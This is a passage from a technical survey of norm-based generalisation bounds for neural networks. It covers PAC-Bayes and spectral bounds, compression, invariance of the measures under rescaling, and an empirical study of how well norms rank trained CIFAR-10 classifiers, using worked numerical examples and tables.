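where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the posterior is from the prior. Neyshabur and colleagues use Gaussian noise with standard deviation s on every weight, and the prior is the same noise around zero. The divergence is then the sum of all squared weights divided by 2s², or Σ‖Wᵢ‖_F²/(2s²). More noise makes the divergence smaller, so the proof uses as much noise as the margin allows.

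The next step is to find out how much that is. Suppose the noise adds a matrix Uᵢ to layer i, with a spectral norm of at most 1/d of the layer's own. Neyshabur and colleagues prove that the output then moves by at most

e · B · ‖W₁‖₂ ⋯ ‖W_d‖₂ · Σᵢ ‖Uᵢ‖₂/‖Wᵢ‖₂.

The proof bounds the error one layer at a time. Each layer multiplies the error it receives by at most (1 + 1/d)‖Wᵢ‖₂ and adds a new error from the noise in its own weights. Over d layers, the factors of 1 + 1/d multiply to less than e ≈ 2.72.

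In a ReLU network, one layer can be scaled up and another down without changing the function, so the proof can assume that every layer has the same spectral norm, β. The spectral norm of an h×h noise matrix is about s√h, up to constants and a logarithm. Hence the output moves by about dBβ^(d−1)s√h. If this is less than γ/4, no margin changes by more than γ/2, and a result about noisy networks carries over to the original one. The largest permitted noise is therefore about

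s = γ / (dBβ^(d−1)√h).

Putting this s into the divergence gives, apart from constants and logarithms,

(B²/γ²) · d²h · ‖W₁‖₂² ⋯ ‖W_d‖₂² · Σᵢ ‖Wᵢ‖_F²/‖Wᵢ‖₂².

This is the number of examples the bound requires, and its last factor is the sum of the layers' stable ranks. The Frobenius norms come from the distance between the trained weights and the centre of the prior, and the spectral norms come from the tolerance to noise. The prior has to be fixed before training, but s depends on β, which is known only afterwards. Neyshabur and colleagues solve this by proving the bound for a grid of possible values of β, which loosens it only slightly.

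The PAC-Bayes formula is simpler than spectral complexity but never gives a better bound. The sum of a matrix's row lengths is at most √h times its Frobenius norm, with equality when all rows are equally long. Bartlett and colleagues use this inequality to derive the PAC-Bayes result from their own. *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026) still starts from the version with equal noise on every weight.

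Neyshabur and colleagues also compared their bound with the VC dimension, which is about d²h² for d layers of width h. In the most favourable case, where B/γ times the product of spectral norms is about 1, their bound is better only if the typical stable rank is well below h/d. An untrained square layer has a stable rank of about h/4, which is too high for their bound to be better in any network with more than four layers. A norm-based bound can improve on counting weights only if training has given the matrices special structure.

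### A ten-layer example

Consider a network with ten layers of width 100, which has 10 × 100 × 100 = 100,000 weights. Suppose every weight matrix has rank 10 and all its nonzero singular values are 1. Let B/γ be 1, and ignore constants and logarithms.

Each squared Frobenius norm is 10, so their product is 10¹⁰. The bound with the factor √d multiplies this by 10 and requires 10¹¹ examples. The spectral norms are all 1, so their product is also 1. If the rows of each matrix are equally long, each has length √(10/100) ≈ 0.316, and the 100 lengths sum to about 31.6. The squared spectral complexity is then 10³ × 31.6² ≈ 10⁶. The PAC-Bayes formula gives the same value, 10² × 100 × (10 × 10).

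In the last column of the table, the only change is that one of the ten singular values in each layer rises from 1 to 2. The layer's inputs have no component in the corresponding direction, so the outputs on the training data, and hence the margins, stay the same.

| Bound | Required examples grow as | All ten singular values 1 | One of the ten raised to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frobenius product, factor 2 per layer | 4^d · ∏‖Wᵢ‖_F² | 10¹⁶ | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ |
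| Frobenius product, factor √d | d · ∏‖Wᵢ‖_F² | 10¹¹ | 1.4 × 10¹² |
| Spectral complexity | ∏‖Wᵢ‖₂² · (Σ(‖Wᵢᵀ‖₂,₁/‖Wᵢ‖₂)^(2/3))³ | 10⁶ | 3.4 × 10¹¹ |
| PAC-Bayes | d²h · ∏‖Wᵢ‖₂² · Σ stable ranks | 10⁶ | 3.4 × 10¹¹ |
| VC dimension | d²h² | 10⁶ | 10⁶ |

Even in the favourable case, the two spectral-norm bounds only match the VC bound, which is ten times the number of weights. With 50,000 training examples, they limit the error to √(10⁶/50,000) ≈ 4.5, or 450%. The Frobenius product with the factor √d gives a limit of about 141,000%.

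The spectral bounds are much worse in the second case because the squared spectral norms multiply to 4¹⁰, or about a million. This outweighs the fall in each layer's stable rank from 10 to 3.25. A product of norms describes an input that lines up with the strongest direction of every layer in turn, which real inputs need not do.

The constants that Neyshabur and colleagues give in their proof also matter, raising the requirement in the favourable case from 10⁶ examples to about 10¹¹. With these constants, the proof guarantees that the predictions stay the same only if the noise on each weight is at most 0.00008, which is less than 0.3% of a typical weight in this network (about 0.03).

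### Compressing a trained network

In *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach* (2018), Arora, Ge and colleagues returned to counting parameters, but in a compressed copy of the network. Suppose the copy has q parameters with r possible values each, and its outputs stay within γ of the original's on the m training examples. The copy's error on new data is then at most the original's margin-based training error plus a term of order √(q log r / m).

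The PAC-Bayes formula has a short proof that removes small singular values and counts the parameters left. If we remove every singular value of W below a fraction δ of the largest, each one that remains contributes at least δ²‖W‖₂² to the squared Frobenius norm, so at most (stable rank)/δ² remain. A matrix of rank k and width h needs 2hk parameters. To keep the output within the margin in the worst case, δ has to be about γ/(3dB · ‖W₁‖₂ ⋯ ‖W_d‖₂). Adding up the parameters across layers then gives the sum of stable ranks, with the same factors in front as in the PAC-Bayes formula.

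The proof also shows how loosely the stable rank measures the number of parameters. In the ten-layer example, δ is 1/30, so the proof bounds the rank by 900 × 10 = 9,000 for a matrix with only 100 rows.

Arora and colleagues attribute the looseness of norm-based generalisation bounds to the worst-case assumption that later layers amplify an error as much as their spectral norms allow. They added Gaussian noise to a layer's input in VGG-19, a trained image classifier. The noise had a tenth of the input's norm, and its size relative to the activations fell rapidly in later layers.

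They explain this with a calculation for a single matrix. If one adds Gaussian noise, scaled by the length of x, to an input x, the expected squared change in the output divided by the squared output is

‖W‖_F² ‖x‖² / ‖Wx‖².

This ratio is never smaller than the stable rank, and it equals the stable rank when x lies along the direction the layer amplifies most. A layer with low stable rank can therefore amplify its input more than noise, but only if the input aligns with the directions the layer amplifies strongly. One can measure this alignment on the training data, layer by layer.

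To exploit it, Arora and colleagues compress each matrix by storing its inner products with random matrices of +1s and −1s, which makes the compression error resemble Gaussian noise. Their bound contains the "layer cushion" μᵢ, the largest number for which the output of layer i is at least μᵢ‖Wᵢ‖_F times as long as its input, for every training example. A second cushion, μᵢ→, describes in a similar way how the later layers treat the signal. For a fully connected network, the required number of examples grows as

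(c²d²/γ²) · max‖f(x)‖² · Σᵢ 1/(μᵢ² μᵢ→²),

where c measures how much the ReLUs shorten the signal. The size of the actual outputs, ‖f(x)‖, has replaced the product of spectral norms.

The improvement over earlier norm-based bounds was large. VGG-19 fitted all its CIFAR-10 training images and misclassified 7.55% of the validation images. The tightest of the earlier bounds, by Bartlett and colleagues, had a capacity term of about 10¹⁵, even without its depth and logarithmic factors. Dividing that term by the 50,000 training images and taking the square root gives an upper limit on the error of about 14 million per cent.

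Under the new bound, many of the later layers were highly compressible. Layer 12, for instance, has 2,359,296 weights but an effective count of only 22,735. The early layers compressed poorly. Layer 6 has 589,824 weights but a larger effective count, 3,457,882. That layer alone puts the limit on the error rate above 800%, again without constants, so the bound is still vacuous, though it is orders of magnitude better than its predecessors.

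It also applied only to the compressed copy. *Compression Implies Generalization* (Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2021) later extended the argument to the original network.

### Bounds that use the rank directly

Much evidence suggests that trained matrices have low rank, but ordinary peeling cannot use this to tighten a bound. Each step of peeling maximises the stretching of one average vector, and a rank-1 matrix aligned with that vector can stretch it as much as any full-rank matrix with the same spectral norm. *On Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Low Rank Layers* (Pinto, Rangamani and Poggio, 2024) therefore uses a version of complexity with a separate random number for each output of a layer. A rank-1 matrix cannot match many independent random numbers at once, so this version depends on rank.

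They combined the layers with a chain rule by the mathematician Andreas Maurer, which keeps the ranks from multiplying across layers. For networks of width h and rank r, their bound is of order

‖W₁‖₂ ⋯ ‖W_d‖₂ · C₁^d · d · r · √(h/m),

where C₁ is a universal constant. Its value matters a great deal. With C₁ = 1, the ten-layer example requires 10⁶ examples, no fewer than spectral complexity. Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025), in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, estimate that C₁ is at least 11, which would raise the requirement to more than 10²⁶. Pinto and colleagues conjecture that a more careful proof could remove the exponential factor.

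Ledent and colleagues' own bounds combine norms with parameter counting. They use the Schatten formula with a power p between 0 and 2. For p below 1 the result is only a "quasi-norm", because it no longer satisfies the triangle inequality. Dividing by the largest singular value gives a soft count of directions:

S_p = (σ₁/σ₁)^p + (σ₂/σ₁)^p + …

S_p is the stable rank at p = 2 and approaches the ordinary rank as p approaches 0. For the 1,000×1,000 matrix with one singular value of 1 and 999 of 0.01, S_p is 1.1 at p = 2, 11 at p = 1, 101 at p = ½ and 1,000 in the limit.

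Their proof splits each matrix in two at a threshold. Few singular values can lie above it, so that part has low rank and the proof counts its parameters. The part below it may have many directions, but its Frobenius norm is small, so a norm-based cover is enough. Choosing the threshold to balance the two costs produces the bound. With the same width h and the same p in every layer, and with zero reference matrices, the main term requires a number of examples that grows as

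d · (dB‖W₁‖₂ ⋯ ‖W_d‖₂/γ)^(2p/(p+2)) · h^(1+p/(p+2)) · Σᵢ S_p(Wᵢ)^(2/(p+2)).

The exponent on the product of spectral norms is 0 at p = 0, ⅔ at p = 1 and 1 at p = 2, whereas in the older bounds it is always 2. At p = 0 the product remains only inside logarithms, and the requirement becomes width × rank × depth². Counting all the weights gives a requirement of width² × depth².

For the ten-layer example, this gives 100 × 10 × 10² = 10⁵ examples, a tenth of what spectral complexity requires. Raising one singular value to 2 does not change this figure, because the rank is still 10. With 50,000 examples the limit is 141%, which is still vacuous because it exceeds 100%.

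The gain is smaller when the rank is only approximately low. Suppose the other 90 singular values of each matrix are 0.01 instead of zero. The rank is then 100, and p = 0 gives 10⁶. The bound holds for all p, so one can choose p after training, and p = ½ gives about 660,000. The small singular values still raise the bound considerably, even though they barely affect what the network computes.

Ledent and colleagues tested the bounds on fully connected networks for handwritten digits (MNIST) and convolutional networks for CIFAR-10. As they widened the layers of the digit networks, the accuracy and generalisation gap stayed roughly constant, while their bounds rose more slowly than the competing ones. However, they made the conditions favourable by encouraging low rank in the digit networks with extra linear layers and strong weight decay, and by limiting the spectral norms of the CIFAR-10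 networks to 1. They also left out constants and logarithms for every bound, which is common in this literature but means that the plotted values are not error limits. They state that for large networks the bounds remain vacuous unless one optimises them aggressively.

Some bounds do fall below 100%, mostly by other means. Arora and colleagues credit Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy with using numerical optimisation to obtain a non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bound for MNIST in 2017, but add that the bound gives little insight into which properties of a network are favourable. Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter have since argued that the whole approach of bounding a class of functions may not explain generalisation in deep learning.

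Norm-based bounds have been non-vacuous in a narrower setting. Ledent and colleagues cite a 2022 bound by Felix Biggs and Benjamin Guedj whose main term contains Frobenius norms without an extra width factor. It applies to the error of a randomised two-layer network with smooth activation functions instead of the ReLU. Versions for a single fixed network do contain the width factor.

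## Normalisation choices and what each one leaves unchanged

The PAC-Bayes proof could assume that all layers have the same spectral norm because one layer of a ReLU network can be scaled up and another scaled down by the same factor without changing the function. This rescaling can, however, change the value of a complexity measure. Two sets of weights that compute the same function have the same generalisation gap, so a measure that gives them different values depends on something other than the function. Normalising a measure makes it invariant to some of the weight changes that preserve the function, but usually not to all of them.

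### Rescaling layers and units

For any positive number c, the ReLU satisfies φ(cz) = cφ(z), so multiplying one layer's weights by c and dividing the next layer's by c leaves the network's function unchanged. Suppose two layers each have a squared Frobenius norm of 4. Multiplying the first by 10 and the second by 1/10 changes the squared norms to 400 and 0.04, so their sum rises from 8 to 400.04 while their product stays at 16. Both stable ranks also stay the same, because each is a ratio of two norms of the same matrix and the scaling factor cancels.

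Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, used this kind of argument against the popular idea that networks generalise well when training ends in a flat minimum, a solution where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. Consider a ReLU network with a single hidden unit, w₂φ(w₁x), that should output 1 for the input 1. For positive weights its squared error is (w₁w₂ − 1)², which is zero at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). Where the error is zero, its largest curvature is 2(w₁² + w₂²), which is 4 at the first point and 200.02 at the second, although the two networks compute the same function. Dinh and colleagues proved that rescaling can make the curvature arbitrarily large at any minimum of a ReLU network with one hidden layer, unless the curvature there is zero.

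Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026) argue in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* that it is unreasonable to expect a layer's Frobenius or spectral norm to predict how well the layer is trained, because rescaling can give either norm any positive value. Rescaling does not change the stable rank or the tail exponent α, which describes how the largest squared singular values are distributed, so the objection does not apply to them.

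Their conclusion about norms is too strong for networks that share a training recipe. Rescaling shows that a network's function does not determine its layers' norms, but ordinary training may never produce two neighbouring layers whose norms differ a hundredfold. Weight decay discourages such a difference because it penalises the sum of squared norms, which in the example is smallest, at 8, when the two norms are equal. Practitioners also have a reason to start from balanced weights. *Path-SGD* (Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and Srebro, 2015) reports that stochastic gradient descent did far worse from a rescaled starting point than from a balanced one that computed the same function.

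Rescaling a single unit means multiplying the weights into it by a positive constant and dividing the weights out of it by the same constant. Like rescaling whole layers, this preserves the network's function, but it changes more of the measures. In the table below, both weight matrices start as √2 times the 2×2 identity, so the network doubles each positive input and replaces each negative one with zero.

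| | Original | First layer × 10, second ÷ 10 | One hidden unit: in × 10, out ÷ 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared Frobenius norms | 8 | 400.04 | 204.02 |
| Product of squared Frobenius norms | 16 | 16 | 408.04 |
| Product of squared spectral norms | 4 | 4 | 400 |
| Stable rank of each layer | 2 | 2 | 1.01 |
| Effective rank of each layer | 2 | 2 | 1.36 |

In the last column, both stable ranks are close to 1, even though the network still passes on two independent numbers. A low stable rank can therefore reflect how scale is divided among the units.

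### The scale of the scores

Scaling up the last layer changes the function but not its predictions, so the bounds divide a product of norms by the margin. A normalised margin is the inverse ratio, the margin divided by the size of the weights.

Farhang, Bernstein and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Generalization by Controlling Normalized Margin*, define two versions for a training example x with margin γ. The Frobenius-normalised margin is

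γ · (√h₁/‖W₁‖_F) ⋯ (√h_d/‖W_d‖_F) · √n/‖x‖,

where hᵢ is the number of units in layer i and n is the number of input values. If every weight in a two-layer network doubles, a margin of 1.5 becomes 6, but each of the two layer factors halves, so the normalised margin stays the same. The square roots are there because an untrained layer with hᵢ units typically has a Frobenius norm of about √hᵢ, which makes its factor about 1.

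The spectrally normalised margin is

γ/R · √n/‖x‖,

where R is the spectral complexity. In Bartlett and colleagues' original version, one average size for the whole training set replaces the length of the individual input. They plotted the margins of all training images for a network trained on CIFAR-10 with true labels and one trained with random labels. The raw margins looked similar. After normalisation the random-label margins were clearly smaller, although Farhang and colleagues later reversed this order by controlling the margins during training.

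### Normalised training and test loss

Larger scores can also lower the cross-entropy without changing any predictions. Liao, Miranda and colleagues removed this effect in *A Surprising Linear Relationship Predicts Test Performance in Deep Networks* (2018) by dividing each layer by its Frobenius norm and recomputing the loss.

They needed networks with the same architecture and zero training error but different test performance. To get them, they first trained each network on CIFAR-10 images with a different share of the labels shuffled, and then on the true labels. For a three-layer network, the normalised losses lay almost exactly on a straight line:

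test loss ≈ 0.836 × training loss + 0.377.

A straight line fitted to the normalised losses accounted for 99.98% of the variance in test loss. In a similar experiment with a five-layer network, the unnormalised losses showed no apparent relationship. Other choices of norm also gave a straight line. Liao and colleagues concluded that classical generalisation bounds are surprisingly tight once the loss is normalised.

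This result may be less impressive than it looks, because the division probably shrank the scores so much that every network was close to a classifier that gives all ten classes the same score. Such a classifier has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.30, and the two losses on this line are equal at about that value. The reported error of the fit also implies that the test losses had a standard deviation of only about 0.003. Cross-entropy is nearly linear in the scores when they are almost equal, so the slope would mean that the correct class's average advantage in score on test images was about 84% of its advantage on training images.

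When a network was trained on random labels, its normalised training and test losses were both close to ln 10, yet it made no training errors and its test accuracy was at chance level. Nearly equal losses therefore place no useful limit on the gap between training and test error. The experiments do support the narrower claim that the normalised training loss can order networks of one architecture by their normalised test loss. Test error rose roughly in step with the normalised test loss, but Liao and colleagues acknowledge that no theorem guarantees this.

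### Batch normalisation

Many networks apply batch normalisation between a layer's matrix and its ReLU. For each unit, it subtracts the mean of the unit's values over the current batch of examples, divides by their standard deviation, then applies a learned gain and shift. If a unit has the values 1 and 3 on a batch of two images, the subtraction and division give −1 and 1. Weights ten times larger give 10 and 30, which also become −1 and 1.

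Rescaling the weights into a unit therefore doesn't change the function, even if the next layer isn't adjusted to compensate. This makes the product of norms an unreliable measure of capacity, since multiplying one such layer's weights by ten multiplies the product by ten but leaves the function the same. Rescaling only some rows of the matrix also changes the stable rank.

Norms computed directly from the saved weight matrices of a batch-normalised network include a scale that has no effect on its output. Absorbing the normalisation into the weights before measuring them removes this scale. After training, the network uses a fixed mean and standard deviation for each unit, so the normalisation is linear and can be absorbed by multiplying the unit's row of weights by its gain and dividing by its standard deviation. If the original row grows tenfold, so does the standard deviation, and the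 absorbed row stays the same. Jiang and colleagues and Liao and colleagues both used this method.

### The reference matrix

Most of the measures so far use a layer's distance from zero as its size. Measuring its distance from its initial weights instead counts only what training changed. Suppose training adds a change of norm 5 to one 512×512 layer and a change of norm 10 to another, each perpendicular to initial weights with a norm of about 22.6. The second layer is twice as far from its initial weights as the first, but the norms of the trained weights are about 23.2 and 24.7, a difference of only 7%.

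Bartlett and colleagues suggest the identity matrix as the reference for a residual network, in which a layer adds its output to its input. Such a layer computes x + Wx before any nonlinearity, so its full matrix is I + W, and subtracting the identity leaves W.

With a nonzero reference, such as the initial weights, a layer's distance from the reference does not scale in proportion to its weights. Suppose training leaves a layer at its initial weights, so the distance is zero. Multiplying the layer by ten and dividing the next one by ten preserves the function, but the distance becomes nine times the layer's initial norm. This rescaling also affects the spectral complexity, because its correction term divides a distance by a norm and the two no longer grow in proportion. The spectrally normalised margin is therefore fully independent of scale only when the reference is zero. The initial weights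 may also be unavailable, as they were for most of the published models that Mason-Williams and colleagues studied.

Even the distance a layer moved during training can be irrelevant to the network's function. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained 100 fully connected networks to recognise handwritten digits, with an average test accuracy of 96.8%, and then returned single layers to their initial weights. For several middle layers, many of the networks still performed well, but the layer's tail exponent moved from about 4 to well outside the range of 2 to 6 that its proponents associate with good training. They report that the result extends to other measures of the spectrum. The tail exponent is unaffected by rescaling, but resetting a layer changed it, even though resetting can also have little effect on the output.

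### Width and shape

The factors √hᵢ in Farhang and colleagues' margin correct for the larger norms of wider layers. Dividing the stable rank by its value for a random, untrained matrix of the same shape corrects for the layer's shape. If a 1,024×1,024 layer and a 4,096×1,024 layer both have a stable rank of 200, this ratio is 78% for the first and 44% for the second. The tail exponent also depends on shape and needs its own correction.

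However, dividing by size can introduce a dependence on width. Copying every hidden unit along with its incoming weights, and halving all the outgoing weights, widens a network without changing the function it computes. In a two-layer network, this multiplies the first matrix's singular values by √2 and divides the second's by √2. The product of the Frobenius norms, the product of the spectral norms and the stable ranks all stay the same. But the Frobenius-normalised margin rises by a factor of √2, because the hidden layer has twice as many units. In a deeper network, a matrix between two hidden layers keeps its stable rank while its dimensions double, so the ratio of its stable rank to its size halves.

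Correcting for a matrix's size is useful for judging how far training has moved it from randomness, but less suitable for comparing the complexity of functions computed by networks of different widths.

### Convolutions

A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called kernels, across an image. With k×k kernels, its weights form an array of size (output channels) × (input channels) × k × k. The simplest way to get a matrix is to reshape this array, with one row per output channel. The alternative is to write out the full operator, which maps the whole input image to the whole output. *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2023) treats this operator as a fully connected layer in which the same weights recur along the diagonals.

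The two matrices can have quite different spectra. For example, the kernel (1, 1) adds neighbouring values. Its reshaped matrix is a single row with one singular value, √2, and a stable rank of 1. On four values arranged in a circle, its full operator is a 4×4 matrix with singular values 2, √2, √2 and 0, and a stable rank of 2. The kernel (1, 0) copies the signal. Its reshaped matrix also has a stable rank of 1, but its full operator on the same four values is the identity, with a stable rank of 4.

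Only the full operator's spectral norm is the most the layer can stretch an image. For a k×k kernel that moves one pixel at a time, this norm is between one and k times that of the reshaped matrix. Over ten layers of 3×3 kernels, the two products of spectral norms could differ by a factor of up to 3¹⁰, or 59,049. The full operator's squared Frobenius norm also grows with the size of the image, because the operator repeats the same weights at every position.

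Jiang and colleagues note that the main norm-based bounds for fully connected networks do not apply directly to convolutional ones. They use an extension by Konstantinos Pitas, Mike Davies and Pierre Vandergheynst, which replaces the width h in the PAC-Bayes formula with k² times the number of channels, for k×k kernels. With 3×3 kernels and 96 channels on a 32×32 image, this gives 864, compared with a width of 98,304 if the layer were treated as fully connected.

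### Combining the layers

A sum of norms changes under layer rescaling and a product does not, but a product makes networks of different depths hard to compare. Jiang and colleagues therefore also computed a rebalanced sum, which is the sum of squared norms after rescaling has made all layers equal in size:

d · (‖W₁‖_F² ⋯ ‖W_d‖_F²)^(1/d).

The rebalanced sum is also the smallest sum that layer rescaling can reach. For two layers, each with a squared norm of 100, the product is 10,000 and the rebalanced sum is 200. For eight layers, each with a squared norm of 16, the product is about 4.3 billion and the rebalanced sum is 128. The deeper network therefore ranks as far more complex by the product but simpler by the rebalanced sum.

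This choice had a large effect in Jiang and colleagues' experiments. Among CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in depth, the rank correlation τ with the generalisation gap was −0.909 for the product of squared Frobenius norms and 0.913 for the rebalanced sum. Across all the networks, τ rose from −0.297 for the product to 0.418 for the sum. The two measures rank networks of the same depth identically, so the whole improvement comes from comparisons between networks of different depths.

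Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The sum of log norms ranks networks exactly as the product does, whereas their mean gives the typical size of a layer regardless of depth. Averaging the log-Frobenius or log-spectral norms over layers removes the rescaling problem. In the first example, ln 400 and ln 0.04 add up to ln 16, the same as ln 4 plus ln 4. Mason-Williams and colleagues write that averaging their norm-based measures over layers does not remove the problem, but this is true only of the plain norms.

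### The path norm

The path norm is calculated from the product of the weights along each path from an input to an output, rather than from each layer separately. The ℓ₁ path norm is the sum of the magnitudes of these products, and the ℓ₂ path norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. If a unit's incoming weights grow tenfold and its outgoing weights shrink tenfold, every path through it keeps the same product, so the path norm does not change under layer or unit rescaling.

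With the earlier layer's rows (1, −2) and (3, 1) and output weights of 1 and 2, the four path products are 1, −2, 6 and 2. The ℓ₁ path norm is 11, and the ℓ₂ path norm is √45, or about 6.71.

A deep network has too many paths to list, but one pass through the network is enough to compute the norm. The ℓ₂ version is the square root of the summed outputs when every weight is squared and every input is set to 1. In the example, the hidden units receive 1 + 4 = 5 and 9 + 1 = 10, and the output is 5 · 1 + 10 · 4 = 45. Gonon and colleagues show that this method fails for networks with max-pooling, which passes on only the largest of several values, unless one first replaces the pooling units with linear ones.

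Neyshabur and colleagues measure a network by the largest length of any unit's incoming weight vector, raised to the power of the depth. The ℓ₂ path norm is the smallest value of this measure that unit rescaling can produce. In the example, the best rescaling gives all three units incoming weights of length 2.59, so the path norm is 2.59² ≈ 6.71. *Data-Dependent Path Normalization in Neural Networks* (2015) proposed a family of measures under which batch normalisation and training with the path norm are special cases of one method.

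The ℓ₁ path norm, like a product of spectral norms, limits how much the output can change. If no input value changes by more than 0.01, the output in the example changes by at most 0.11. Gonon and colleagues proved that the path norm is never larger than the corresponding product of layer norms, and it can be much smaller. Suppose one hidden unit has an incoming weight of 1,000 and no outgoing weights, and another has an outgoing weight of 1,000 and no incoming weights. The product of the spectral norms is a million, but the network always outputs zero and its path norm is zero.

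A bound can respect these symmetries and still be too loose to be useful. Gonon and colleagues computed a path-norm bound for ResNet18, a standard image classifier, trained on ImageNet, and it was about 30 orders of magnitude too large to match the observed generalisation error. Removing many weights lowered the bound by up to 13 orders of magnitude. The path norm counts every path as if all its units were active, and it adds the magnitudes of paths that may cancel each other. Their framework does not cover attention, so it does not apply to transformers.

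### The local learning coefficient

Another option is to measure the loss around a solution in a way that does not depend on the parameterisation. As ε shrinks, the volume of the region of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the solution's loss shrinks roughly as ε^λ, where λ is the local learning coefficient. With one weight w and a loss of w², the region has width 2√ε, so λ is ½, while a loss of w⁴ gives a λ of ¼. A lower λ means that a larger share of nearby weights does almost as well, which indicates a simpler solution.

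For the network with one hidden unit, the region is a thin strip around the curve w₁w₂ = 1. Its width shrinks in proportion to √ε at every point on the curve, so λ is ½ at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), even though the curvature differs by a factor of 50. If the two weights had independent effects on the loss, λ would be 1.

The blog post *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong* presents a method by Edmund Lau, Daniel Murfet and Susan Wei for estimating λ in real networks. The method samples weights around the solution using gradients and noise, with a restoring force that keeps the samples close. The estimate depends on the strength of this force and other settings, and it can be negative or infinite. The usual force pulls equally on all weights, so rescaling them can change the estimate even though it does not change λ.

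The entries in the table below use zero as the reference matrix, except for the distance from the initial weights, and apply after any batch normalisation has been absorbed.

| Measure | Layer rescaling | Unit rescaling | Scaling all scores | Copying all hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared Frobenius norms | changes | changes | changes | changes |
| Distance from initial weights | changes | changes | changes | changes |
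| Product of Frobenius or spectral norms | same | changes | changes | same |
| Either product divided by the margin | same | changes | same | same |
| Frobenius-normalised margin | same | changes | same | changes |
| Spectrally normalised margin | same | changes | same | changes |
| Loss after dividing each layer by its Frobenius norm | same | changes | same | same |
| Stable rank or effective rank | same | changes | same | same |
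| Stable rank divided by matrix size | same | changes | same | changes |
| ℓ₁ path norm | same | same | changes | same |
| ℓ₂ path norm | same | same | changes | changes |
| ℓ₁ path norm divided by the margin | same | same | same | same |
| Local learning coefficient (exact value) | same | same | can change | can change |

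## Do norms rank trained image classifiers correctly?

A measure can be unaffected by every kind of rescaling and still be unrelated to generalisation. The direct test is to train many networks until they all fit their training data, then check whether the networks with smaller values of the measure also have smaller generalisation gaps. In the best-known study, most norms ranked the networks poorly, and a bound based on spectral norms ranked them mostly backwards. Later studies also found norms unreliable, but they differ on which norms fail and in which direction.

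### 2,187 networks with equal training loss

Jiang and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, varying seven hyperparameters (settings chosen before training): depth, width, batch size, weight decay, learning rate (the size of each training step), optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into steps) and dropout (the share of units switched off at random at each step). Each hyperparameter had three values. For example, depth was 2, 4 or 8 blocks of three convolutional layers, and dropout was 0, 25% or 50%. Training one network for every combination gave 3⁷ = 2,187 networks. Five repetitions and a further run on photographs of house numbers gave consistent results.

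Jiang and colleagues stopped training each network when its cross-entropy on the training data reached 0.01. If every network had trained for the same number of steps, those that learned faster would have fitted the data more closely, and the training loss alone could have predicted the generalisation gap. The team left out data augmentation for a similar reason, since networks trained with it often can't reach 0.01 and tend to generalise better. Fewer than 5% of the networks missed the target, and the team discarded them.

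Despite this control, the final losses varied slightly, because the loss was estimated from a sample of the training data to save time. Even these small differences had a rank correlation (τ) of 0.149 with the gap, about twice that of the sum of squared weights.

### Why plain τ misleads

Kendall's τ compares all pairs of networks. Two-thirds of the pairs in this experiment differ in depth, and only 0.6% differ in exactly one hyperparameter. Depth also had a strong effect, since the deeper of two otherwise identical networks had the smaller gap about 95% of the time. A measure can therefore get a respectable τ by reflecting depth and nothing else. Four invented networks show how:

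| | 2 blocks, no dropout | 2 blocks, dropout | 8 blocks, no dropout | 8 blocks, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation gap (points) | 20 | 16 | 10 | 8 |
| Measure | 5 | 6 | 1 | 2 |

The measure agrees with the gap on the four pairs that differ in depth and disagrees on the two that differ only in dropout, so Kendall's τ is (4 − 2)/6 = 1/3.

Jiang and colleagues' alternative, Ψ, gives each hyperparameter equal weight. For each hyperparameter, they group networks that differ only in that setting, compute τ within each group and average the results. Ψ is the mean of the seven averages. In the example, the average is 1 for depth and −1 for dropout, so Ψ is 0. They calculate that in the real experiment, a measure that tracked depth perfectly and was otherwise random would have a τ of 0.362 but a Ψ of only 0.11.

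### The scores

The table gives the results for five of the seven hyperparameters, followed by the two overall scores.

| Measure | Depth | Width | Dropout | Learning rate | Weight decay | τ | Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral bound | −0.908 | −0.240 | −0.762 | −0.665 | −0.073 | −0.537 | −0.434 |
| Frobenius distance from initial weights | 0.526 | −0.166 | −0.833 | −0.718 | −0.669 | −0.263 | −0.341 |
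| Parameter norm | 0.330 | −0.170 | −0.516 | 0.174 | 0.124 | 0.073 | 0.052 |
| Path norm | 0.934 | 0.178 | 0.270 | 0.049 | 0.338 | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| Number of weights | −0.909 | −0.171 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| Best sharpness measure | 0.824 | 0.269 | 0.148 | 0.762 | 0.741 | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| True gap plus noise | 0.717 | 0.360 | 0.657 | 0.536 | 0.388 | 0.714 | 0.487 |

The spectral bound is the convolutional version of the PAC-Bayes formula, with zero as the reference matrix. Sharpness is how much the training loss or error rises when the weights are perturbed. The best version here uses the worst-case perturbation, scaled to the size of each weight, and scores a network as sharper if a smaller perturbation raises its training error to 10%. The last row adds random noise with a standard deviation of two percentage points to the true gap, which shows how well an almost perfect measure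 could do.

Ψ is easier to judge as a percentage. Ignoring ties, (1 + Ψ)/2 is the average share of single-hyperparameter comparisons that a measure ranks correctly. That share is 28% for the spectral bound, 66% for the path norm and 76% for the best sharpness measure, compared with 50% for guessing.

The distance from the initial weights did badly. Networks that had moved further usually had smaller gaps, although several theoretical arguments suggest that staying close to the starting point should improve generalisation. The correlation between distance and gap was negative even among networks trained without weight decay, which Jiang and colleagues had suspected as the cause because it pulls weights towards zero and so away from their initial values. Dropout is a more likely cause, at least in part, because more dropout usually narrowed the gap and seems to have made the norms larger.

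The parameter norm's overall score is near zero because it ranked networks correctly more often than not when depth varied, but incorrectly when dropout varied. The path norm was the only one of these four norms with a positive score for every hyperparameter, but much of its success came from depth. Its average score over the other six hyperparameters is only 0.21.

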